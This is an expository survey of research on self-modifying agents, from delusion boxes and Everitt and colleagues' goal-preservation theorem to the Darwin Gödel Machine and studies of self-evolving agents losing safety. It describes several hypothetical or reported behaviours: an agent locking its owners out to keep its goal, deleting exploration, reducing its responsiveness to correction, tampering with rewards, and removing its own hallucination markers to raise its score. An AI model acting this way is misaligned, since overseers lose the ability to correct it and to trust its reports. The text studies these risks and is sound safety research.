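Orseau and Ring compare four types of agent that differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future. Their utility functions indicate what sort of offer could tempt each of them:

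- A reinforcement-learning agent gets its utility from reward, so a large enough reward will do.
- A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches a goal, which it can reach only once, and prefers to reach it early. It would accept if the environment achieved the goal sooner for a simpleton than the agent could by itself.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation that it predicts correctly. An environment could tempt it by promising to become perfectly predictable.
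- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It would need an offer of information that it could not collect by itself.

The first three agents might accept an offer that leaves them with a very dull future, but the knowledge-seeking agent could gain only from an environment that kept surprising it.

In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau explain that self-modification makes these agents mortal, meaning that an agent can change its code so that it no longer optimises its utility function. They then add a "delusion box", which lets the agent replace its own observations. They argue, without always giving a full proof, that the reinforcement-learning agent will set the box to show the maximum reward. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, it will do so at the latest once it gives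 the box's existence a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$. For an average reward of 0.6, this threshold is about 0.71. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using it, because it would learn nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulation as it can fake rewards.

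Using the delusion box affects how an agent treats its own code once the environment can overwrite that code, even though using the box, like seizing a reward terminal, is not self-modification. An agent that has set its reward permanently to 1 can lose reward only if something alters its program. Ring and Orseau consider a special case where the program can only stay as it is or become a simpleton that receives no reward, and where the agent can still see what is happening outside the box. In this case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code, so it preserves its goal very well but does nothing useful for its designers.

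An agent whose only goal is to survive may also stop exploring. If an action seems to make the environment delete the agent's program for one step, the agent may avoid that action forever, much as AIXI does under a dogmatic prior. The knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as expected when the environment can alter its code, but it becomes more timid.

### Choosing the next policy or the next goal

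Everitt and colleagues give two models of self-modification. In the first, each action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\, p_{t+1}).$$

The world action $\check a_t$, such as digging, affects the environment. The name $p_{t+1}$ refers to the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that the agent will use at the next step. A name could be the text of a program, which an interpreter turns into a policy. If the agent always names the policy it already has, it is non-modifying. If its current policy is the only one with a name, the agent cannot change its policy, and the model reduces to the standard fixed-policy agent.

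Names are necessary because the actions cannot include every policy. A policy assigns an action to every possible history, so there are more policies than actions. Some policies therefore have no name, and the agent cannot adopt them.

In the second model, the agent names its next utility function instead:

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\, u_{t+1}).$$

From then on, it acts optimally for $u_{t+1}$. The models are closely related because naming a utility function amounts to naming the best policy for it. Conversely, any ordinary policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

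Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that submits its moves through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The models also cover cruder events, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer, because these too change the agent's later policy.

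Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers in both models. The agent can make any change that has a name, at any time, and it knows which change each action makes. They reason that if an agent with all these options makes no harmful change, an agent with fewer options will not either. They also assume that beliefs and utility functions are "modification-independent", meaning they depend on world actions and percepts but not on which rewrites the agent has made. This assumption excludes the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment rewards the agent merely for having different code.

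### Three ways to value a rewrite

The standard value function does not settle how an agent should judge a rewrite. The agent may evaluate the future by its present utility function or by the one it will have then. It may also expect its present policy to choose its later actions, or the policy it has named. Everitt and colleagues study three combinations. Write $u$ for the utility function the agent has when it makes the calculation, and $u_{k+1}$ and $\pi_{k+1}$ for the utility function and policy that its action at step $k$ puts in place. The three value functions are

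$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h_k a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{k+1}(h_{k+1}) + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{k+1})\,\big],\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_k a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h_{k+1}) + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}(h_{k+1})\,\big],\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q^{\text{re}}(h_k a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u(h_{k+1}) + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h_{k+1})\,\big].
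\end{aligned}
$$

As before, $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the value of the action that $\pi$ takes after history $h$. The realistic function needs no $\pi$ on the left-hand side, because the action determines the next policy.

Suppose someone offers the gold robot a rewrite that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The robot digs at this step whether or not it accepts. If it accepts, it uses the new utility function to make decisions from the next step on. A robot with constant utility has no reason to prefer digging to idling, so assume it idles.

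The hedonistic robot already uses the new utility function to score the outcome of this step. It values accepting at $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and digging forever with its old goal at 6. Postponing the change by one step would be worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$, so it accepts immediately.

The ignorant robot values outcomes only by gold and expects to dig forever, however it modifies itself, so it values both options at $0.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6$.

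The realistic robot also scores everything by gold, but it foresees that it will idle after the rewrite. Accepting is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.6$, so it refuses.

| Robot | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice | Result, measured in gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 6 | Accepts | 0.6 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent | 0.6 or 6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 6 | Refuses | 6 |

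Everitt and colleagues prove the hedonistic case in general. A policy that always sets its utility to 1 achieves the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The result holds even if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts what its new policy will do. After the change, the agent may care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down.

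The ignorant agent makes the same mistake as AIXI, which assumes that it will choose all its later actions by the same rule. Everitt and colleagues prove that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in the rewrite they make at some step. The agent might therefore rewrite itself or not, and it might do serious damage by accident. Hibbard's rule about strict improvement would protect the ignorant robot here, but only if the rewrite brings no benefit of its own. If the terminal used for the rewrite also handed out a nugget, raising this step's gold to 0.7, the ignorant robot would value the offer at $0.7 + 5.4 = 6.1$ and accept. The realistic robot would value the same offer at 0.7 and refuse.

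### The goal-preservation theorem

A realistic agent does well by its original goal almost by definition, as Everitt and colleagues admit, because the realistic value function measures expected success by that goal and correctly predicts the effects of self-modification. Their theorem concerns the policies that the agent may later adopt. If the first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic value function, then at every step $t$

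$$Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h_t\,\pi_t(h_t)\big) = Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h_t\,\pi_1(h_t)\big)$$

for every history $h_t$ that the agent's own actions can lead to. The subscript 1 means that the original utility function does the scoring. The current policy $\pi_t$ may be a different program from $\pi_1$, but it always picks an action that is just as good by the original goal.

Under an "essentially non-modifying" policy, the agent may change its code, but the change never lowers its expected utility, by its original standard, in the situations it actually reaches. This allows two kinds of rewrite. The robot can switch to a program that digs the right-hand seam first if both seams are equally rich. It can also adopt a program that would throw away all its gold after entering the north tunnel, provided it never enters that tunnel.

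The proof goes step by step through time:

1. By assumption, the first policy picks an action with the highest realistic value.
2. Suppose that the policy at step $t$ also picks such an action. This action names the next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$.
3. Suppose that $\pi_{t+1}$ would make a bad choice after some percept. The agent could instead have taken the same world action and named $\pi_1$, which would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one.
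4. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so naming $\pi_1$ would have had a strictly higher expected value. The action at step $t$ was therefore not the best available, which contradicts step 2.
5. So $\pi_{t+1}$ picks the best action after every percept, and the same reasoning applies to the step after that.

Step 3 needs modification-independence because without it the two names might lead to different percepts. For the gold robot, naming the idle program instead of the digging program lowers the value by $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, so no optimal policy names the idle program.

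Unlike Hibbard's result, the theorem covers every optimal policy and needs no rule about ties. Designers also don't have to penalise self-modification in the utility function. Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage because some rewrites are useful, such as one that makes the agent compute faster without changing its behaviour much. A penalty that exempted only the useful rewrites might be hard to specify.

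But the theorem implies that the agent will keep its original goal whether or not it was a good one. Suppose the robot's owners realise that they wanted silver and plan to install the new goal before the next step. If the robot goes on digging, it expects 0.6. If it spends this step locking the owners out and then digs for gold, it expects $0 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. The model does not include changes made by other people, but Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist them.

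The agent may also remove features that its designers added deliberately. Suppose they make the robot take a random action one time in a hundred so that it keeps exploring, and the robot believes that a random action earns nothing. Digging is then worth 5.94 in total instead of 6, so the robot has a reason to delete the exploration, even if there is a much richer mine that it would have found by chance. Similarly, if designers let the agent replace its utility function as it learns what people want, the agent has a reason to stop learning. Dewey's weighted pool, which amounts to a single fixed utility function, avoids this particular incentive.

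### Cases that break the assumptions

The theorem applies only to an agent that plans. A planning robot would refuse the rewrite, but suppose engineers train a robot with the same goal by trial and error, restoring its original code after each trial. If the robot happens to make the rewrite and its score rises from 0.6 to 1 per step, training reinforces the rewrite, just as it would reinforce seizing a reward terminal.

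An agent that plans must also foresee what the change will do. Suppose the gold robot can fit itself with a faster arm that raises its yield to 0.7 per step from the next step on, but a fault in the arm's software might stop it from ever digging again. If it gives this fault probability $q$, fitting the arm is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 7(1-q)$, and the robot does it if

$$0.6 + 6.3(1-q) > 6, \qquad \text{that is, if } q < \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

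A robot that estimates the probability at 0.05 when it is really 0.5 will fit the arm and expect to gain, though its true expected value falls to 3.75. It kept its goal and used it to judge the change, but its forecast was wrong. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly which changes its actions make, and they say that learning about these changes is an important next step.

The remaining assumption is that the agent's goals give it no reason to change them. A utility function could break this assumption, for example by assigning 1 to every step at which the robot is no longer a gold collector. Becoming a stamp collector would then be worth up to 10, so the robot would do it to satisfy its present goal. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by making utility independent of modifications.

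Other agents can also give an agent with an ordinary goal a reason to replace that goal. The 2018 literature review by Everitt and colleagues gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which may make it easier to strike deals. Suppose a mining company can read the gold robot's code and will work only with machines that value keeping their word. Cooperation would bring the robot 0.8 per step from the next step on, so adopting the new goal is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.8$, and the robot gives up caring only about gold. As with the Simpleton Gambit, this happens because somebody responds to the agent's code, whereas the theorem assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions.

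The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent seizing its reward channel or using a delusion box. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess program might refuse to rewrite its goal but still tamper with the chessboard program that supplies its rewards.

### Extending the fixed model

Everitt and colleagues prove that a best self-modifying policy exists by matching each self-modifying policy with a fixed agent's policy that takes the same world actions. For example, a robot that digs for three steps and then turns itself into an idler acts exactly like a fixed robot whose policy is "dig for three steps, then idle". The realistic value of the self-modifying policy equals the standard value of the fixed agent's policy. An earlier theorem guarantees that a fixed agent has a best policy. Adding "keep this policy" to it produces a self-modifying policy that no other can beat.

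In this case, researchers solved the problem of self-modifying agents by extending the standard model of a fixed agent. They kept its histories, beliefs and discounted utilities, added one more part to each action, and reused an existing theorem. To do this, they first had to understand how a fixed agent evaluates its options.

However, the fixed model did not determine the right extension. If an agent can name only its present policy and utility function, the hedonistic, ignorant and realistic value functions all assign the same values. A designer who studied only fixed agents could therefore choose any of the three without noticing a difference, but two of them can go badly wrong once the agent can rewrite itself.

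The extension also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. To compute the realistic value function, the agent must work out what every possible later version of itself would do over the whole future. The theorem does not cover an agent that errs in this calculation, and an agent that cannot predict a more capable successor needs some other reason to trust it.

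## What changes when the self-modifying agent is imperfect

Everitt and colleagues proved their goal-preservation theorem for an agent that never miscalculates. All real machines sometimes do, so the theorem is useful in practice only if a nearly perfect agent nearly preserves its goal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that this depends on the kind of imperfection. An agent with slightly wrong goals or beliefs does not get worse over time if it always makes the best choice given them. But when an agent's choices are slightly suboptimal, the loss can grow exponentially until the agent achieves nothing.

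### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek and colleagues keep the model in which each action includes the name of the next policy. They measure how bad the agent has become by step $t$ as the gap between the most any policy could still achieve from there and what the agent's current policy will achieve. They do not discount this gap for the steps that have already passed, because they take the viewpoint of people around at step $t$.

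They consider four imperfections, each of limited size:

- *Suboptimal choices.* The agent's action is worth at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best one.
- *Wrong goals.* The agent's utility function differs from the correct one by at most $\varepsilon$ after every history. Suppose one seam yields gold worth 0.6 per step and another 0.54, but errors of 0.03 make both look worth 0.57. The gold robot may then dig the poorer seam forever, which loses 0.06 per step and 0.6 in total.
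- *Wrong beliefs.* The agent's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a robot thinks that each of two mine shafts has a 1 per cent chance per step of collapsing for good. In fact one never collapses and the other has a 2 per cent chance. The robot has no reason to choose the safe one.
- *Wrong discounting.* The agent uses a discount factor $\gamma$ that is lower than the correct one, $\gamma^*$, so it is too impatient.

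| Imperfection | Upper bound on the loss at step $t$ | Example with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | $\min\big(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\; 1/(1-\gamma)\big)$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$: 0.1 at step 1, 2.4 at step 31, 10 from step 45 |
| Wrong goals | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$: 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$: 1.65 at every step |
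| Wrong discounting | about $(2(\gamma^*)^{H}-1)/(1-\gamma^*)$ | $\gamma^* = 0.99$: 87 at every step |

The most utility an agent could get is 10 in the first three examples and 100 in the last. $H$ is the number of steps after which the agent gives utility half as much weight (about 6.6 for $\gamma = 0.9$). In each example, the worst possible loss is within a constant factor of the bound.

Only the bound for suboptimal choices depends on $t$, but a loss that stays constant can still be very large. Suppose an agent can get either a utility of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever after. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. With the correct discount factor of 0.99, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2, so the agent has lost 86.4 by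 its choice.

The 2016 theorem still applies to an agent that optimises perfectly but has errors in its goals, beliefs or discounting, so those errors do not grow. The agent refuses any rewrite that it expects to serve its present goal less well, so every later version is as good as the first by the same, slightly wrong, standard.

"Wrong beliefs" here means mistaken beliefs about how the world responds to the agent. An agent can also be wrong about what a rewrite will make it do, like the gold robot that fitted itself with a faulty arm. In this model, that mistake counts as a suboptimal choice, and it was a large one because the robot lost 2.25 out of 6.

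### A small error over many rewrites

The exponential bound has a short proof. Suppose that at step $t$ the agent loses $\delta$. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks this to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent's first choice was within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so

$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

The losses can come this close to the limit even in a very simple world. The gold robot can get 6 by digging forever. Suppose its first program makes a choice that falls short of the best by at most 0.06, or 1 per cent of that 6. At each of the first 44 steps, the current program digs and names the program for the next step. The 44th program names one that idles forever.

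| Step | What the current program does | Loss from this step on | Limit, $0.06/0.9^{t-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digs, names program 2 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 11 | Digs, names program 12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 21 | Digs, names program 22 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 31 | Digs, names program 32 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| 41 | Digs, names program 42 | 3.94 | 4.06 |
| 45 | Idles forever | 6 | 6 (nothing more to lose) |

None of the first 44 programs loses any gold at its own step. Each hands over to a successor whose loss is 11 per cent greater, because the bad outcome is one step closer.

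Better accuracy only delays the collapse, and a tenfold smaller error delays it by 22 steps. Making the robot more patient has a larger effect. With a 1 per cent error, the robot can start idling after 7 steps if $\gamma = 0.5$ and after 459 steps if $\gamma = 0.99$.

The bound also holds only on average over what the agent might see. Suppose fog has a 1 in 200 chance of appearing at the first step, and the robot adopts a program that idles forever after fog. Its expected loss is $0.005 \times 0.9 \times 6 = 0.027$, within the permitted 0.06. But if the fog comes, the robot is already useless at step 2.

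Whether this is a problem depends on why the agent discounts. If the robot's owners themselves care very little about step 45, they have lost at most 0.06 by their own standard. Tětek and colleagues worry about designers who care about the distant future but make the agent discount it, for instance because planning that far ahead would take too much computation.

The robot could lose this much without modifying itself, since the fixed policy "dig for 44 steps, then idle" loses the same amount. A fixed agent does better only if its choices stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every step, as they would if one decision procedure of known accuracy made each choice afresh. Such a procedure would dig at step 45, because idling for even one step loses 0.6. Self-modification removes this safeguard, since the program in charge at step 45 is whichever one the previous program selected. If each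 new program were also guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the loss would never exceed $\varepsilon$.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will do so badly. The cases also leave out people who correct the agent. If the owners reinstalled the first program every 20 steps, the robot in the table would never reach the program that idles. Tětek and colleagues argue that knowing it makes mistakes would not necessarily help an agent. This knowledge might make it wary of rewriting itself, but its reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors. They consider the question worth studying.

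### When edits outrun the evidence

The agents in this model have fixed beliefs about how the world responds, and the question is how well they act on them. A system that learns from limited data can go wrong in another way, by changing how it learns. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (first released as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*), study an agent that learns to classify examples. It may edit five parts of itself:

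- its representation, which determines the set of rules it can learn;
- its architecture, or how its components are connected;
- its algorithm for updating on data;
- its substrate, meaning the kind of computer and memory it runs on;
- its "metacognitive" part, which decides which edits to consider and approve.

The agent makes an edit when it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility, as calculated from the evidence it has. This utility might be its score on the available examples.

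Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a learner that classifies numbers between $-1$ and $1$ by the sign of a polynomial. It can raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility. Suppose it has ten examples with labels chosen by coin toss. A polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign up to $d$ times, so one of degree 9 can match any labels on the ten examples. As the learner raises the degree, its score on these examples climbs to 100 per cent. On new examples it will still be right only half the time, because the labels are random.

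The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree 9, it is 10. A set of rules is "PAC learnable" ("probably approximately correct") if, for any required accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to find a rule nearly as good as the best in the set, whatever the source of the examples. A standard theorem shows that a set of rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

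Wang and colleagues apply this theorem to all the rules that the agent could reach through its own edits. Write $\mathcal{G}$ for this collection. The agent keeps a learning guarantee if and only if there is a number $K$ such that

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) \le K < \infty.$$

A self-modifying agent may be able to fit any labels even if each version of it is simple. Suppose every edit replaces the agent's whole set of rules with a single hard-coded rule. Each version then has a VC dimension of 0, since one rule can label the examples in only one way. But if the edits can install any rule, the agent can fit any labels by choosing the right edit.

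A better updating algorithm cannot restore the guarantee once the reachable collection has infinite VC dimension. A change of architecture matters when it changes which rules are available. Moving to another general-purpose computer makes no difference, but moving to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can make a learnable problem unlearnable.

The proof that an agent will destroy its own ability to learn needs the strong assumption that its utility includes a bonus for capacity itself. It also requires that there is always an edit that raises capacity without fitting the evidence worse. Under these conditions, the agent's capacity grows without limit, whereas an agent that cares only about fitting ten examples might stop at a polynomial of degree 9. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent without the bonus can still cross the boundary if nothing caps its capacity, but this is weaker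 than showing that it will.

### Two gates for approving edits

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it passes two tests. The new set of rules must lie within a fixed collection whose VC dimension is at most $K$. The new version must also do better than the old one on separate validation data by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$. Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the collection, and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting.

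Suppose $\varepsilon_V = 0.03$ and $\tau = 0.02$, so the measured error has to fall by 0.08. The old version's true error may be 0.03 lower than measured and the new version's 0.03 higher, but the real improvement is still at least $0.08 - 0.06 = 0.02$. If the first version has an error of 0.30 and the best rule in the collection has 0.10, the agent can make at most ten such edits.

The size of $\varepsilon_V$ depends on the cap and on the number $n_V$ of validation examples:

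$$\varepsilon_V \approx c\,\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\delta_V$ is the permitted probability of error. Halving $\varepsilon_V$ therefore takes four times as much data. The agent can reuse the same validation data for many edits, but only if the collection and the thresholds were fixed before anyone looked at that data.

The two tests protect against the kind of decline in the table of programs, since with high probability no accepted edit makes the agent worse. This guarantee depends on assumptions that a planning agent would often break. The examples must come independently from an unchanging source, whereas a robot that digs in different places changes what it will see next. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than such worst-case theory would predict.

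The tests also have to stay in force. An agent that can edit the procedure for approving edits may have a reason to weaken it, and a second procedure protecting the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the procedure unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to it to preserve the same cap. They do not claim that this solves the regress. Making the procedure unchangeable is the simplest remedy, and it puts a fixed-physics component inside a self-modifying agent.

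### The argument for teachability

In the position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) draw on this work to argue more broadly that a safe agent must both behave acceptably now and remain "teachable". An agent is teachable if people can still correct it after any edits it is allowed to make, and the correction will carry over to new cases. Teachability matters because behavioural tests examine the current policy, but a self-modifying agent may later change how it learns.

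One example is an agent that learns from task reward and from human correction. If each edit reduces the weight on correction by 10 per cent and leaves the weight on reward unchanged, a correction has about 12 per cent of its original effect after twenty edits. The agent may still perform its task as well as before, and the procedure for receiving corrections still runs.

They expect agents to have an incentive to make such edits, because corrections can interfere with whatever the agent is maximising. This is a hypothesis that they don't prove for their own model, though it fits the earlier result that a realistic agent has a reason to stop its designers from changing its goal. They accept the objection that keeping an agent teachable reduces its performance, but reply that the loss is worthwhile in high-stakes uses, like the distance a driver leaves for braking. They also accept that hard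 limits on an agent's actions are often the safest local defence, but argue that such limits don't ensure that anyone can retrain the agent when circumstances change.

The link between the theorem and teachability is weaker than the position paper suggests. The theorem concerns agents that can reach too many rules, whereas much of the paper's argument concerns agents that can no longer represent a correction or respond to it. An agent with a single hard-coded rule is learnable in the PAC sense, because it needs no data to find the best rule in a set of one, but nobody can teach it anything. Capping capacity therefore doesn't ensure teachability, and Wang and colleagues propose a separate minimum level of responsiveness to correction. The position paper also lists different editable parts, replacing architecture and substrate with the agent's stored memory and source of reward, which the theorems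 do not treat as separate parts.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives little support for the claim. They trained one classifier up to a fixed limit on the total size of its updates and another well past it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. The gap between test loss and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the stated variations were 0.034 and 0.037. After the same corrective training, the classifiers improved on held-out examples by 0.0050 and 0.0044, with variations of 0.0039 and 0.0033. Neither classifier edited itself, so the experiment measures the effects of longer training. Wang and colleagues call it a toy study and do not present it as evidence about deployed systems.

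### Agents that edit their own code

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, contains an early experimental task on self-modification. An agent walks towards a goal and can drink whisky on the way. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards the agent acts at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the goal. The task tests whether a learning algorithm accounts for a change in its own later behaviour, something the ignorant value function fails to do. The designers chose the one possible modification in advance, so the task cannot show what happens when an agent invents its own.

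The Darwin Gödel Machine does invent its own. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and test each rewrite instead. They began with a simple coding agent built around a language model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then went as follows:

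1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. This agent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

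After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer control over editing files and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

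The improvements carried over to another language model and between benchmarks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the search, the original agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the improved agent scored 59.5 per cent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

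Scores on the Polyglot benchmark illustrate the statistical problem that Wang and colleagues describe. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, the gain was only 16.5 points, almost a third less. Some of this difference may be noise, since 50 tasks is a small sample, but a shortfall is to be expected when a system uses a limited test to pick the best of many versions.

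Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, where each agent could only build on the latest one that could still edit code. A bad rewrite then made later improvements harder, which is a mild form of the compounding in Tětek and colleagues' model. The full system could return to an earlier agent, and it could keep agents that scored lower than their parents. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepts only improvements, such as the two gates, would have rejected both ancestors.

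The machine changes less of itself than its name suggests, because its language model stays frozen and it cannot edit the procedure that selects, tests and stores agents. It also does not choose a rewrite by calculating the expected utility of every later version. The experiment therefore does not test the goal-preservation theorem, but it does show that a system can improve itself without proofs, at least where the task is programming and better programming helps with the next rewrite.

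Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but warn that a benchmark that leaves out safety could amplify misalignment over successive versions. A 2026 blog post, tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon*, gives a second-hand report of gaming, in which an agent with the same rise from 20 to 50 per cent also learned to remove its own hallucination-detection markers. If those markers fed into its score, deleting them would improve the score without making its statements more accurate. This is the same problem as a robot seizing its reward terminal, except that this agent can reach the measure through its own code.

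Later systems have fewer fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and their performance has improved across several domains. If a system can change the procedure for approving edits, the guarantee from the two gates no longer holds unless something else protects it.

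### Safety decline in self-evolving agents

An edit that improves an agent's performance on a task may also weaken something that nobody is measuring. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects in agents that change through their own experience, including changes to the language model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps by which the agent handles a task).

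Some systems change their own model by training on tasks they set themselves. In one of these, a model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. Its responses to harmful requests became less safe as training went on, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5 to only 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

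Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned in its memory. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests then fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour remained stable for fifty rounds and then deteriorated suddenly. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began to offer refunds too readily. In 40 other cases, Shao and colleagues gave leading models memories that the researchers had written themselves. With these memories, the models often chose what had earned good ratings over what served the user. Without them, no model gave an unsafe response.

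Shao and colleagues ran 20 rounds of automatic workflow optimisation on ordinary programming problems. The resulting workflow generated three answers and selected one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

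The tool experiments show that agents handle tools carelessly, but they are weaker evidence of decline because they don't compare the same agent before and after it evolved. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a model might write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate test, the best of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of software projects that contained hidden malicious code. When explicitly told to check for safety, that model refused 69 per cent.

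The coding agent's network stayed frozen while its memory filled up, so in the formal sense it may have followed one policy throughout. An agent can become less safe through what it remembers even if nothing has rewritten it, and testing it with an empty memory would not reveal this.

These experiments do not contradict the goal-preservation theorem, which covers only agents that plan their own rewrites. The procedures that changed these agents rewarded success at tasks and gave no weight to refusing harmful requests. The decline also does not clearly match the exponential curve in Tětek and colleagues' model. It was gradual in the self-trained models and sudden in the customer-service agent. Testing that model would require an agent that evaluates its own rewrites with a known error, and a measure of how much value it loses after each rewrite.

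## How an agent can trust a successor it cannot simulate

The goal-preservation theorem assumes that an agent can work out what every later version of itself would do. The most direct way is to simulate the successor by running its program in every situation it might meet and checking each action. Suppose the gold robot designs a successor that examines a thousand times as many digging plans before each choice. To reproduce one of those choices, the robot has to examine all the plans itself, at its own speed. It has to repeat this for every situation, and if the successor receives one yes-or-no signal per step, there are over a million possible histories after twenty steps. The robot's memory must also hold the successor's program and data alongside the robot's own. A parent that could do all this would have to be the larger machine, and it would have little reason to build the successor.

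### Trust without prediction

People often trust machines whose behaviour they cannot predict in detail. *Vingean reflection*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its makers could not predict its exact moves, but they studied how it searched the tree of possible games and concluded that the search aimed at winning and was good at it.

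Vingean reflection is reasoning about agents one cannot simulate, especially those very similar to oneself. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what a much more intelligent mind would do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares that treats an agent's reasoning about its future versions as one part of keeping a self-improving system aligned with human interests.

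In a formal model, the parent may prove only general statements about the successor's actions, such as "for every action $b$, if the successor takes $b$, then $b$ is safe". To prove that the successor will take action number 7, and that number 7 is safe, the parent would have to predict the successor's choice, which it cannot do.

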